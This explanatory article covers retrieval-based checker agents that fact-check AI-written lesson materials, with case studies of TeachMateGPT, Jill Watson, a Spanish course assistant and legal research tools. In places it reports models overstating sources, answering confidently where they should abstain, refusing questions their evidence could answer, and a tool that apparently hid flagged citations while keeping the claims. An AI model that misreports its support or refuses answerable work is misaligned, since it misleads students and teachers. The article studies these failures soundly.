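# Retrieval-based expert agents that check AI-written teaching materials for factual errors

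## Factual errors in AI-written lessons and the idea of an expert checker

Teachers use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write lessons, quizzes and answers to students' questions, but some of what the models write is false. A retrieval-based expert agent, or checker, is a language-model program that checks the facts in finished text from another language model, the generator. It looks up the same subject in textbooks and course notes, flags the statements that seem wrong and, in many designs, rewrites them before a student sees the text.

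American teachers' use of AI to plan lessons nearly doubled in a single school year, according to *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a report from EdReports, which reviews school curricula.

### Errors that reached classrooms

In August 2026 Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its pupils a bound agenda for the year. A parent found bizarre errors in it and the school district warned families, the local broadcaster WDRB reported (Schanie, *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky*). *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* (Novak, 2026) lists some of the errors: a map of the United States with Illinois as "Vitoiis" and Kentucky as "Venecky", a nonsensical periodic table, and a solar system with "Sature" in place of Saturn and an extra planet, "Marc". About a week after the first story, Schanie reported in *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated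 agenda* that the school had designed the agenda itself. It was one of only three schools in the district to print their own.

Nobody has established which tool made the pictures. Novak asked four chatbots for the same map. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude drew accurate ones, but Google's Gemini produced a map with a state called "Nontana", so the fault had become less common by then but still occurred. The case is vivid but is a weak argument for a fact-checking agent, because anyone who had looked at the agenda would have seen the problem, and a checker that reads only text would miss errors inside images.

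Evidence from Houston is thinner. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026), a short item from a local radio station, relays a report of classwork with misspelled or made-up places on a map, animals that did not look right, and a story whose characters changed names partway through. Checking the story against a textbook would not reveal the name changes, because they contradict only earlier parts of the story.

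Commercial materials have similar problems. Reporters at Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, searched the marketplace Teachers Pay Teachers in the summer of 2026 and quickly found what looked like AI-made products, including an alphabet with no letter F. Schimke, in the outlet's Colorado newsletter, also describes a poster that showed the inventor of the potato chip as a firefighter in a gas mask. The head of the marketplace's parent company replied that AI-generated products made up a "minuscule fraction of a percent" of sales. By October the company planned to ban them altogether, according to *We found what looked like AI slop on Teachers Pay Teachers* (Altavena, 2026). A checker that goes through a text one statement at a time would miss an omission like the missing F, since every letter on the sheet may be correct.

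All of these cases came to light because somebody could see the error at a glance, so they probably give a skewed picture. A lesson that says Saturn takes 12 years to orbit the Sun looks just like a correct one, but Saturn takes about 29 years, and it is Jupiter that takes about 12. A tired teacher will miss the mistake, and a pupil has no reason to doubt it. People propose expert checkers to catch this sort of error.

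### False, and merely unsupported

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that its sources do not support. Hallucinations happen because a model builds a text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the words so far. In a sentence about a giant planet, "12 years" may be about as likely to come next as "29 years".

The definition combines two faults, being false and lacking support in the source, but a statement can have one without the other. Suppose a generator writes a lesson from an astronomy textbook printed in 2004. If the lesson mentions a planet called Marc, the statement is false and the book does not support it, so any sensible check should catch it. If the lesson says that the Cassini spacecraft plunged into Saturn in 2017, the statement is true, but a book from 2004 cannot support it. If the lesson says that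 the solar system has nine planets, the book supports the statement, but it is false by the current count of eight, which dates from Pluto's reclassification in 2006.

A retrieval-based checker can directly test faithfulness, which is whether the retrieved passages support a text. Faithfulness is a proxy for truth, and how good a proxy depends on the books. With this book, a checker that strictly enforced faithfulness would delete the sentence about Cassini and approve the claim about a ninth planet.

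### Retrieval, and what makes an agent an expert

The looking-up part has a standard method, retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It fetches passages from a chosen set of documents, the source collection, and gives them to a language model to work from. It has five steps:

1. A program cuts the source collection into passages, often a paragraph or so each.
2. A second, smaller model (an embedding model) converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program stores them all in a database.
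3. When a query comes in, the embedding model converts it into a vector *q* in the same way, and the database returns the passages whose vectors *p* lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two, *q·p* / (|*q*||*p*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common.
4. The program pastes those passages into the language model's prompt, next to the query and an instruction to rely on them.
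5. The language model writes its response, ideally with a reference to the passage it used.

A generator can use RAG before it writes, with the student's question as the query. A checker uses RAG after the lesson is written. Its query is a statement from the lesson, such as the one about Saturn's 12 years, and its response is a verdict. If step 3 retrieves the paragraph on orbital periods, the checker can flag the sentence and replace the number with the correct figure. The checker can rely only on its training if step 3 retrieves a paragraph on Saturn's rings instead.

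An "agent" here is a language model inside a program that lets it take several steps, such as running a search, reading the result and searching again. Developers use "expert" more loosely. They may call an agent an expert because it has a collection of sources on the subject, because it has subject rules (for instance, that a chemical equation must balance or that a multiple-choice question must have exactly one correct option), or because it has tools such as a calculator, which is more reliable than written text for checking arithmetic.

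Alternatively, the expert checker may have only a prompt, such as "you are an experienced astronomy teacher". This may help a little by changing what the model attends to, but it adds no new information about Saturn. If the generator and the "expert" are the same underlying model, whatever led it to produce the 12-year figure is still there when it checks the lesson. Jean Burk, who writes college-preparation guides, gave KTRH similar advice, which was to give the AI more precise instructions and then ask it to audit the work. This is free and may catch slips, but the AI still has no textbook to check against unless the teacher supplies one.

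### The Georgia Tech plan

The idea of using a course-trained assistant to check a general chatbot goes back at least to 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The Georgia Institute of Technology already had a teaching assistant program, Jill Watson, which answered students' routine questions. The university's researchers had developed it in 2016 and used it in more than 40 online classes, according to AI-ALOE, a Georgia Tech-led research institute on adult and online learning. ChatGPT was far more fluent but far less dependable. *Georgia Tech Is Trying to Keep a ChatGPT-Powered Teaching Assistant From 'Hallucinating'* (Young, 2023) reported that Ashok Goel, the computer scientist in charge of Jill Watson, proposed putting the older program between ChatGPT and the students.

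The researchers would feed Jill Watson the textbook, the slides and the text of the lecture videos for each course. It could then work in either of two ways. It could point ChatGPT to the right part of the textbook before ChatGPT answered, which is RAG in the generator's service. Or it could let ChatGPT answer first and compare the result with the textbook afterwards, which is the expert checker in its original form. The two are easy to run together under the word "grounding", but only the second gives the system a chance to catch an error that already exists. (The version in the team's paper, *Jill Watson*, has ChatGPT answer from passages of instructor-approved course material.)

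That summer the team tried the combination in three online courses with between 100 and 370 students each. Sandeep Kakar, a research scientist on the project, told Young that the answers had been accurate more than 95 percent of the time in tests so far, and the team wanted to get close to 99 percent. Young does not report how many questions were tested or how accurate ChatGPT was on its own, so we cannot tell how much of the accuracy came from the check.

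One failure from the same week is more informative than the percentage. In a test, the chatbot produced a polished citation and summary of a book that does not exist. The system flagged the answer with a warning, "I have low confidence in this answer", but still delivered it. Any count of errors should therefore separate those the system flags from those it stops.

### The case for a checker, and what ExpertAgent measured

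The best argument for the checker does not depend on language models ceasing to hallucinate. Kakar doubted that training could eliminate hallucinations and thought that catching the errors in the models' output might be the best available option. This could work because comparing a sentence with a paragraph is easier than recalling the fact without a source. Teaching also suits this approach, since a course covers limited ground and somebody has already chosen the books. And a program can check every sentence of every worksheet, which no teacher has time to do.

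If a generator gets 5 percent of its statements wrong and an expert checker misses a fifth of those errors, only 1 percent of the statements should still be wrong after checking. This holds only if the checker catches important errors as reliably as other errors, the reference books contain the relevant facts and state them correctly, and fixing one sentence never introduces an error in another. Most of the disagreement about expert checkers is about whether these conditions hold, which is an empirical question.

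Researchers often state the benefit confidently. In *ExpertAgent*, Zhu, Liu and Jiang (2025) present a tutoring system that plans lessons around a running record of what each student has mastered. It splits textbooks and other documents into passages, stores them as vectors, retrieves the relevant ones for each query, and writes a reasoned answer that cites its source. They state that all the teaching content is based on a validated curriculum repository, "effectively reducing hallucination risks".

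They do not measure that reduction, as they did not count false statements with or without retrieval. In an internal test, volunteers (they do not say how many) rated the system on a Likert scale, which records how far people agree with a statement. The averages were 4.33 for expected usefulness, 4.22 for ease of use, 4.22 for having the resources and support to use it, and 2.78 for social influence, meaning roughly whether other people encourage its use. These ratings do not measure accuracy, since a student who believes a wrong answer about Saturn would presumably rate the system as highly as one who got the right answer.

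ExpertAgent also has no separate checking step. It passes retrieved material to the generator and sends the answer directly to the student. In their review of earlier work, Zhu and colleagues warn that a bad retrieval can contaminate the response and lead to confident but incorrect explanations, which are the kind of error a checker is meant to catch. The claim may still be true, but no number is given to support it.

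### Counting what remains

An invented example shows the numbers needed to judge a checker. A generator writes a set of lessons containing 1,000 claims, where a claim is one statement that a person could check on its own. Of these, 50 are false. The checker flags 40 of the false claims, and rewriting corrects 36 of those 40. The checker also flags 20 true claims, and rewriting makes 4 of them false.

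| What happened to the claim | Claims | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, not flagged | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| False, flagged, repaired | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| False, flagged, still wrong after rewriting | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| True, not flagged | 930 | 0 | 0 |
| True, flagged, still true after rewriting | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| True, flagged, spoiled by rewriting | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 18 |

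The catch rate, or recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, here 40 of 60, or about 67 percent. The other 20 flags are false alarms. The residual error rate is the share of claims still wrong at the end, here 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 percent. In general, the residual error rate is (*F* − *R* + *S*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of claims, *F* the number of false claims before checking, *R* the number of repairs and *S* the number of spoiled claims.

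A developer could truthfully advertise that this system "catches 80 percent of errors," but errors fell by only 64 percent because some repairs failed and the system introduced errors into some true claims. The invented book in the Georgia Tech example belongs in or near the table's third row, because the system flagged the answer but the student would still have received it.

Whether a 1.8 percent error rate is good depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per lesson. If a lesson contains 50 claims and errors are independent (in practice they probably cluster), the check raises the chance that a lesson has no errors from about 8 percent (0.95 to the 50th power) to about 40 percent (0.982 to the 50th power). More than half of the lessons would still contain an error.

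The same checker can also introduce errors. It repairs 72 percent of false claims (36 of 50) and spoils about 0.42 percent of true ones (4 of 950). If those rates stay fixed as the generator improves, the checker would cut 10 false claims in 1,000 to about 7. At roughly 6 in 1,000 it would add as many errors as it removes, and below that it would add more. So a result from a weak generator, such as the ChatGPT of 2023, may not hold for a much stronger one, even with the same checker.

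## Finding evidence in course materials, and refusing when there is none

In the example of the 1,000 claims, the checker had the right paragraph for each claim. In practice, the search may miss that paragraph, or the course materials may not cover the point. A good system should then refuse, but it is hard to build one that refuses at the right times.

TeachMateGPT (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), a system for science teachers in Bangladesh, has a separate component for each part of this problem. It writes exam questions in Bangla for Class 8 (pupils of about 13) from a single source, the 156-page national science textbook. A teacher types a request and gets multiple-choice questions or "creative questions", a national exam format in which a short story leads into four sub-questions that progress from recall to analysis.

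### Cutting up the textbook

Many RAG systems split a document after a fixed number of characters, which can separate a definition from its example. TeachMateGPT first splits the book at its chapters, lessons, exercises and other divisions, then splits those units into passages of three sizes. The 14 chapters give 793 passages: 181 large ones of about 3,600 characters, 255 medium ones of about 1,900 and 357 small ones of about 1,100. Small passages suit a request about a single fact, and large ones suit a request about a whole topic. Each passage also links to its neighbours and to the larger passage it came from. If a search finds the definition of osmosis, the program can use these links to fetch the example on the next page.

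This indexing seems worthwhile. When Faria and colleagues removed it, context precision (roughly, how much of the retrieved text is relevant to the request) fell from 0.92 to 0.73. However, the program turns figures into text or drops them, so a fact that appears only in a circuit diagram can never serve as evidence.

Two filters sort requests before any search. In a test with 30 requests, the system answered the nine that were greetings, harmful or off-topic with a fixed reply, and asked for more detail on three of the 21 science requests. The developers set both filters to let doubtful cases through, because wrongly blocking a teacher is worse than running one unnecessary search. As a result, most refusals happen at a later step.

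### Two searches, one ranking

TeachMateGPT searches the passages in two ways. The meaning-based search compares vectors, so it can match a request about osmosis to a paragraph on water crossing a membrane even if the paragraph never uses the word "osmosis". The word-based search is better at matching exact scientific terms. It uses BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

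The program cannot simply add the two scores, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed ceiling. It uses only each passage's position in the two lists, a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

Score(*c*) = Σ *w* / (*k* + rank(*c*))

The sum runs over the searches, *w* is the weight of a search, rank(*c*) is the position of passage *c* in that search's list, and *k* is a constant that softens the advantage of the top places. Faria and colleagues do not give their values. With the common choice of *k* = 60 and a weight of 1 for each search, three invented passages would score as follows:

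| Passage | Rank by meaning | Rank by words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 |
| C | 1 | not found | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

Passage A wins because both searches rank it fairly highly, although neither ranks it first. If *k* were below 2.6, passage B would win instead. Passage C is the best match by meaning, but because the scoring rewards agreement between the searches, it would lose even to a passage ranked 60th in both lists (2/120 = 0.0167). If C is the only passage that answers the request, but in words the teacher did not use, it may never reach the generator.

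After the ranking, the program adds surrounding text to isolated fragments and removes near-duplicates. Faria and colleagues call the removal of duplicates "conflict resolution", but it does not check for contradictions between passages.

### The coverage gate

The program then decides whether it has enough evidence to write anything. It extracts a set *T* of concepts from the request and computes the share of them that appear in the retrieved evidence *E*:

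Cov(*T*, *E*) = |{*t* ∈ *T* : *t* ∈ *E*}| / |*T*|

If the result is below a threshold (again unstated), the program "fails closed", meaning it writes nothing and prompts the teacher for a more specific request.

Suppose a teacher asks for a question on how long Saturn takes to orbit the Sun, and the program extracts the concepts "Saturn", "orbit" and "Sun". The search returns the sentence "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun, and many moons orbit it." All three concepts appear, so coverage is 3/3 and the generator goes ahead. But the sentence doesn't give the length of Saturn's orbit, so the generator has to supply a number from its training and may wrongly write 12 years. The program can also miss a sentence that contains the answer. If it matches words literally, "The ringed planet needs 29 years for one revolution" gets a coverage of 0/3.

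The formula tests whether concepts appear in the passage, but a passage can mention every concept without supporting the claim the generator later makes. No formula could test that claim at this point, because the generator has not written it yet.

Faria and colleagues ran 16 clear science requests through several versions of the search:

| Version | Requests refused | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
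| Both searches, with the gate | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 0.724 |
| Word-based search only | 3 of 16 (18.8%) | 0.682 |
| Meaning-based search only | 5 of 16 (31.3%) | 0.618 |
| Both searches, gate removed | 0 of 16 | 0.649 |

The program refused five requests with the meaning-based search but only two with the combined search, using the same textbook. So the combined search found enough evidence to pass the gate for at least three of those five requests. Those refusals probably came from a poor search, not a gap in the textbook. A teacher who gets the refusal message cannot tell which of the two caused it.

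The table does not show whether the two remaining refusals were right, so the refusal rate of 12.5 percent is not a measure of how well the gate works. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count correct and mistaken refusals because they had no set of requests labelled as ones the system should or should not refuse. They also report that the gate rejects usable evidence when the textbook uses a synonym or when the scanning software has garbled a term.

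In the last row of the table, average coverage is 0.724 with the gate and 0.649 without it, probably because the average with the gate leaves out the two refused requests. In that case, those two would have had an average coverage of about 0.12, and the other 14 would have had exactly the same evidence with or without the gate. Faria and colleagues credit the gate with "a large gain in evidence sufficiency", but a gate adds no passages. Stopping two badly supported requests is still useful, but it doesn't improve the evidence for the rest.

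### The verification agent

Once the generator has written its questions, a verification agent compares each one with the retrieved passages. This is the part of TeachMateGPT that is an expert checker in the sense used here. It gives each item a yes-or-no verdict *b* on whether the evidence supports it, along with scores for faithfulness (*f*), relevance to the request (*r*) and risk of hallucination (*h*). The program accepts the item only if

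*b* = yes, and *f* ≥ θ₁, and *r* ≥ θ₂, and *h* ≤ θ₃

where the θs are thresholds that the developers set. With invented thresholds of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, a question with a "yes" verdict and scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 would fail on hallucination risk alone. Requiring every condition at once should catch more errors at the price of more false alarms. The gain may be small, though, because one agent produces all four values from the same passages, and if it misreads a passage it will probably get several of them wrong together.

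The agent also does no search of its own and works only from the passages that the generator had. If the search returned the sentence about Saturn's moons, the agent can at best report that "12 years" has no support, but it cannot find the correct figure of 29 years.

The agent attaches a warning and an explanation to each item that fails. It does not rewrite or delete anything. It lists the least-supported items first, and the teacher decides what to do.

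The generator is GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o transcribes the scanned pages. Faria and colleagues do not name the model behind the verification agent, so it may share the generator's gaps in knowledge.

The researchers evaluated the system with RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic measures, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Three practising science teachers also rated a sample of questions from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had produced them.

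| Version | Faithfulness | Fit with the curriculum | Overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.68 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Full TeachMateGPT | 0.96 | 4.90 | 4.80 |
| Without the textbook index | 0.86 | 4.05 | 3.95 |
| Without the verification agent | 0.79 | 3.25 | 3.55 |

RAGAS faithfulness is the share of statements that the retrieved passages support, and each version is scored against its own retrieved passages. Plain RAG finds worse passages, so it loses points even for sentences that are true and appear elsewhere in the textbook. These numbers therefore don't show that errors fell from 32 percent to 4 percent.

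RAGAS is also a crude measure for this kind of text. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, compared it with hand labels on 20 answers and found that it counted as unsupported everything the passages did not state, including advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and the sentence "I don't have that information". Every answer scored below 1, even the five that Mohammadi had judged clean. TeachMateGPT's creative questions should score badly by that standard, because each opens with an invented story of at least five sentences. The average of 0.96 suggests that GPT-4.1 did not count the stories as unsupported, or that the scored sample was mostly multiple-choice questions.

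### Why removing the verifier lowers the score

In the last row of that table, removing the verification agent lowers faithfulness from 0.96 to 0.79, the largest drop for any single component. This is odd because the agent doesn't change the questions, and attaching a warning to a false sentence doesn't make the sentence more faithful to the textbook.

The appendices do not explain how the agent could raise the score. They only restate its job, as "the final faithfulness check before teacher presentation". The paper is also inconsistent about what happens to items that fail verification. The main text says that every item that passes goes into the published set of 198 questions, which implies that the others are left out. But an appendix says that the agent's verdict alone does not filter items, and the limitations section says that the agent does not remove them.

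Selection is the most likely explanation. If Faria and colleagues scored only the items that passed, the average would rise without any question improving. For example, if all the drafts averaged 0.79 and the rejected ones averaged 0.3, rejecting about a quarter of them would raise the average of the rest to 0.96. Random variation between runs is a poor explanation, because the reported spread in the teachers' ratings is about 0.1 and the rating for fit with the curriculum fell by 1.65. If the blinding worked, the warnings could not have swayed the teachers either.

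If selection produced the gain, a school would have to discard the failed questions to benefit, which would leave it with fewer. Printing every question would give it the same set that scored 0.79, with some warnings added.

A manual check of the stories in all 55 creative questions and of 15 of the 143 multiple-choice questions found no invented facts, only faults of format and notation. This suggests that the generator rarely invents facts, though the sample is small. The check can't measure how often the verifier catches factual errors, because the sample contained none.

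The fail-closed design also has a gap. When too few multiple-choice drafts pass the checks on format and grounding, a "relaxed pass" keeps drafts that are well formed but only marginally supported. This happened in 2 of 14 test runs.

### A classroom assistant told to refuse

An assistant in a Spanish vocational course had a much simpler way of refusing, with only an instruction in the prompt and no coverage gate. *Design and Evaluation of a RAG-Based Educational Assistant Grounded in Course Materials* (Borrás-Gené, 2026) reports a classroom trial with 19 network administration students and a separate test with 30 prepared questions.

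The June 2026 preprint of the same title describes a program that fetches the five passages with the highest cosine similarity to each question, however low that similarity is, and passes them to GPT-4o mini. The model is prompted to answer only from those passages and to return a fixed message if they do not contain enough information.

The assistant answered all 16 test questions that had full answers in the course materials, and one of the authors rated 13 answers as fully correct and three as partly correct. It also refused seven of the eight questions deliberately chosen from outside the materials. Unlike the TeachMateGPT evaluation, this study counts both correct and mistaken refusals, although the numbers are tiny.

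The eighth question was about Routes in OpenShift, a commercial platform built on Kubernetes, which is an open-source system for running software across many machines. A Route is OpenShift's own way of giving a program a public address. The search returned passages on Kubernetes, and the assistant used them to write an answer they did not support.

According to the preprint, a student had noticed the same thing in the classroom in March 2026. The student said that the assistant refused questions that clearly had nothing to do with the course but sometimes answered closely related ones that the syllabus did not cover. This account makes the failure look less like an accident. Students are also likely to ask questions on the edge of a course, where they are least able to spot a wrong answer.

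The preprint proposes a minimum similarity score as one remedy. That would stop questions about football, but it might not stop the OpenShift question, because Kubernetes passages are close to it in meaning. A threshold high enough to exclude them could also exclude correct passages in unfamiliar wording. TeachMateGPT's coverage gate might do better here, since the words "OpenShift" and "Route" would be missing from the evidence. It would still let the Saturn example through, because the evidence there contains every word of the question but not the answer.

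Even correct refusals can leave students without help. In the preprint's questionnaire, ten of the 19 students said the restriction to course materials sometimes left a question unanswered, and one pointed out that an unexpected technical error could leave a learner stuck. In *Cuando la IA solo puede estudiar tus apuntes* (2026), a blog post about the study, Borrás-Gené suggests adding tiers of material, starting with the official notes, then approved extra resources, then outside sources. A label would tell the student which tier an answer came from.

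### Relevant passages that do not contain the answer

The OpenShift case lacked what researchers call sufficient context. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where Bob was born, and "Bob's mother was born in New York" is relevant but insufficient. The passages become sufficient if they add that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

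An entailment check tests whether a given statement, such as "Saturn takes 12 years", follows from a passage, so it can run only after the generator has written something. A sufficiency check needs only the question and the passages, so it could replace TeachMateGPT's coverage formula at the same point in the process. It would not detect a false source, however. If the question were how many planets there are, an astronomy book from 2004 would pass the check and support the outdated answer "nine planets".

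Language models can make this judgment fairly well. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand, and the answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched the labels 93 percent of the time when its prompt included one worked example. An older entailment model reached 83 percent, even though it was given the reference answers.

Models do not reliably act on that judgment when writing answers. Strong models of 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did well when the passages were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they were not. They still answered correctly in a surprising 35 to 62 percent of cases with insufficient passages, so always refusing in those cases would lose many correct answers. That would be a serious loss for a general chatbot, but it is probably acceptable for course material, because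 a teacher can look up a fact that the system declined to supply but has no reason to check a confident wrong answer.

Instructing a model to answer only from its reference material can greatly reduce unsupported claims. Mohammadi gave two models three-part questions on subjects such as university admissions, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. When told only that this was their reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71 percent of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so on 90 percent. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover a part reduced these rates to 0 and 6 percent. With that instruction, Llama also withheld an answer on 7 percent of the parts that the material did cover. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, but the effect is far too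 large for that to explain it.

The errors that remain despite the instruction are harder to see. The models tended to overstate the material, so that "most programmes require 6.5" in an English test became "the score needed is 6.5". In a science lesson, "most metals are solid at room temperature" could lose the word "most" in the same way and become false, since mercury is a liquid. The passage is the right one and the sentence looks well supported, so a hurried checker would approve it. Mohammadi's automatic judge missed many such cases. When a stronger model judged the same answers, the share of covered parts with an unsupported addition rose from 2 to 17 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 8 to 19 percent for Llama.

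In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested small models in a situation much like the OpenShift one, giving them five highly ranked search passages that did not contain the answer. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when someone had altered a passage to give a wrong answer.

School subjects may be harder than these tests suggest. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a set of tests for RAG systems, found that most models abstained properly when part of a passage was missing, but often made up an answer when the question was ambiguous and they could draw on general knowledge. Most of what a Class 8 textbook covers is general knowledge to a language model. *LIT-RAGBench* also found that some models refused questions they had enough evidence to answer, at rates that varied a lot between models.

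Checkers, like generators, have difficulty recognizing when evidence is missing. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) cites the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in automated fact-checking, in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims where the right verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". A checker that cannot answer "not enough evidence" has to call every unsupported sentence true or false, so it will sometimes delete a correct sentence or approve an invented one.

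Training may help. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four models to estimate, before answering, how likely they were to be right given the evidence they had. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, fell by up to 60 percent. A developer could then set a gate on that probability instead of on the number of matching concepts. The tests covered medical diagnosis and questions that require combining several facts, so we don't yet know whether the method works for lesson material.

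A refusal can itself contain false claims. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that do not exist, reports a hand inspection of 64 refusals. In 23 of them the model went on to make specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of the 64 contained something false. A fixed message like the one in the Spanish assistant avoids this, though it is less helpful to the student.

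Measuring refusals requires knowing which questions the source collection can answer, which can be hard to establish. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) describes a benchmark question labelled "unanswerable" for which 27 competing systems found relevant passages. Such labels penalize a system for finding the answer instead of refusing. A single school textbook is much easier to label accurately. Two teachers could read all 156 pages of the Bangladeshi book and mark which of a few hundred requests it can support. Their labels would make it possible to test the TeachMateGPT gate, which has not yet been done.

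## Sources that are wrong, in conflict or tampered with

A search may find a passage that answers the question but is false. A checker compares a lesson with its source collection, so the better it makes that comparison, the more exactly the lesson will repeat the collection's mistakes.

A checker that always found the relevant passage and rewrote the lesson to match it would still leave the lesson wrong wherever the source is wrong. If the source is wrong on 10 of 1,000 claims, checking would reduce a weak generator's errors from 50 to 10 but increase a better generator's errors from 5 to 10.

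### When the textbook is wrong

The closest thing to an experiment on this problem is *KnowShiftQA* (2024), in which Zheng, Li and colleagues deliberately changed facts in open-source school textbooks in five subjects. For example, they changed the light that night-vision goggles detect from infrared to ultraviolet. They also adjusted the surrounding sentences to keep each paragraph consistent, then wrote 3,005 multiple-choice questions with the altered fact as the correct answer.

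One study tested whether RAG systems follow a textbook when its contents change. The paper warns that its dataset is unsuitable for measuring factual accuracy, but its results show how readily a model repeats a falsehood from its source. When given the relevant passage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose the altered answer on 97.5 percent of the simplest questions. Even the weakest model tested, Mistral-7B, did so on 77.7 percent.

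A checker that used the altered textbook would treat a true sentence as follows:

1. The generator writes "Night-vision goggles detect infrared light."
2. The checker searches the textbook and retrieves the altered paragraph.
3. The entailment check finds a contradiction, so the checker flags the sentence.
4. The checker replaces "infrared" with "ultraviolet" and adds a page reference.
5. A final check finds that the passage fully supports the new sentence.

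This is a true claim spoiled by rewriting, but the checker's own log would record it as a successful repair.

Complete systems, which had to find the passage themselves, repeated the altered facts less often. GPT-4o with the better of two search methods matched the textbook on 97.1 percent of questions before the changes and 73.7 percent after them. Part of this drop may be desirable, although Zheng and colleagues treat it as a loss of performance. GPT-4o chose the altered answer 87.1 percent of the time when given the passage, and the search ranked the right passage first 84.4 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives 73.5 percent, almost exactly the measured result. So the system probably gave the altered answer mainly when it found the altered passage, and otherwise often gave the true answer from memory.

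Developers can suppress even that protection with a prompt. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Jain, Cui and Chen, 2025) used the same altered textbooks to compare search methods. Its prompt called the source "AUTHORITATIVE and CORRECT" and told the model to trust the source over its training. This suited the experiment, which was meant to measure how closely each system followed the book. In a working checker, a similar instruction would make the model invent less but also discourage it from objecting to a false passage.

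A faithfulness score does not reveal the error in this case. The one available signal is a disagreement between the passage and the model's memory. A developer could put each question to the checker twice, with and without the passage, and send any mismatch to a teacher instead of rewriting the sentence. Some mismatches would be false alarms, because the model's memory is sometimes wrong too.

The remedy is to check a second source that is independent of the first. For a plain mistake, such as a wrong definition of a perfect number in one textbook, almost any other book on the subject would do. A worksheet copied from that textbook would not be independent.

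Some faults in a source are harder to find because no single sentence is false. Popular Science's *Many US students won't find accurate climate science in their textbooks* quotes one American textbook: "As temperatures increase, weather patterns worldwide could change." The objection is that the textbooks don't hedge like this about other phenomena. A checker that reads one sentence at a time would find nothing wrong with "could change". It might also flag a lesson that said weather patterns *are* changing, because that claim is stronger than the textbook's.

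### Outdated sources, and sources that do not apply

Some of the most detailed evidence on outdated sources comes from law, where courts can overrule earlier decisions. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools that use retrieval (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). Legal experts graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

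The legal research tools Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on 33 percent. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43 percent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval helped, but much less than the companies' advertising suggested. Magesh and colleagues deliberately used difficult questions and did not present the rates as estimates for ordinary use. LexisNexis's chief product officer told Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate.

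The 33 percent figure mostly reflects faults other than bad sources, though it is often quoted as a measure of them. For Westlaw, reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of the hallucinated answers, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. "Inapplicable authority", meaning a source from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court, or one that a court had overruled, contributed to 23 percent of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 38 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 34 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's. Multiplying these shares by each tool's overall hallucination rate gives roughly 6 to 8 percent of all questions.

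For example, the US Supreme Court overruled the "undue burden" test for abortion laws in 2022, but Lexis+ AI presented it as current law. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described the older ruling, so the citation made the test appear to still be in force. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake even though its collection was up to date and it had three articles that discussed the reversal, one of them in its title.

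Westlaw's database marks overruled cases with a red flag. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's AI tool sometimes stated a rule from such a case without citing the case. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and suppressed the flagged ones. If so, it kept the claim but removed the reader's means of checking it. A system for schools that hides old textbooks from its reference list could do the same.

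These results are now more than two years old. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested newer products in July 2025 on 200 questions, one of which it later dropped. Three legal tools scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80 percent. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 of them. The legal tools generally cited better sources than ChatGPT, except on questions that needed the latest information, where ChatGPT could search the web and the legal tools often searched only their own databases.

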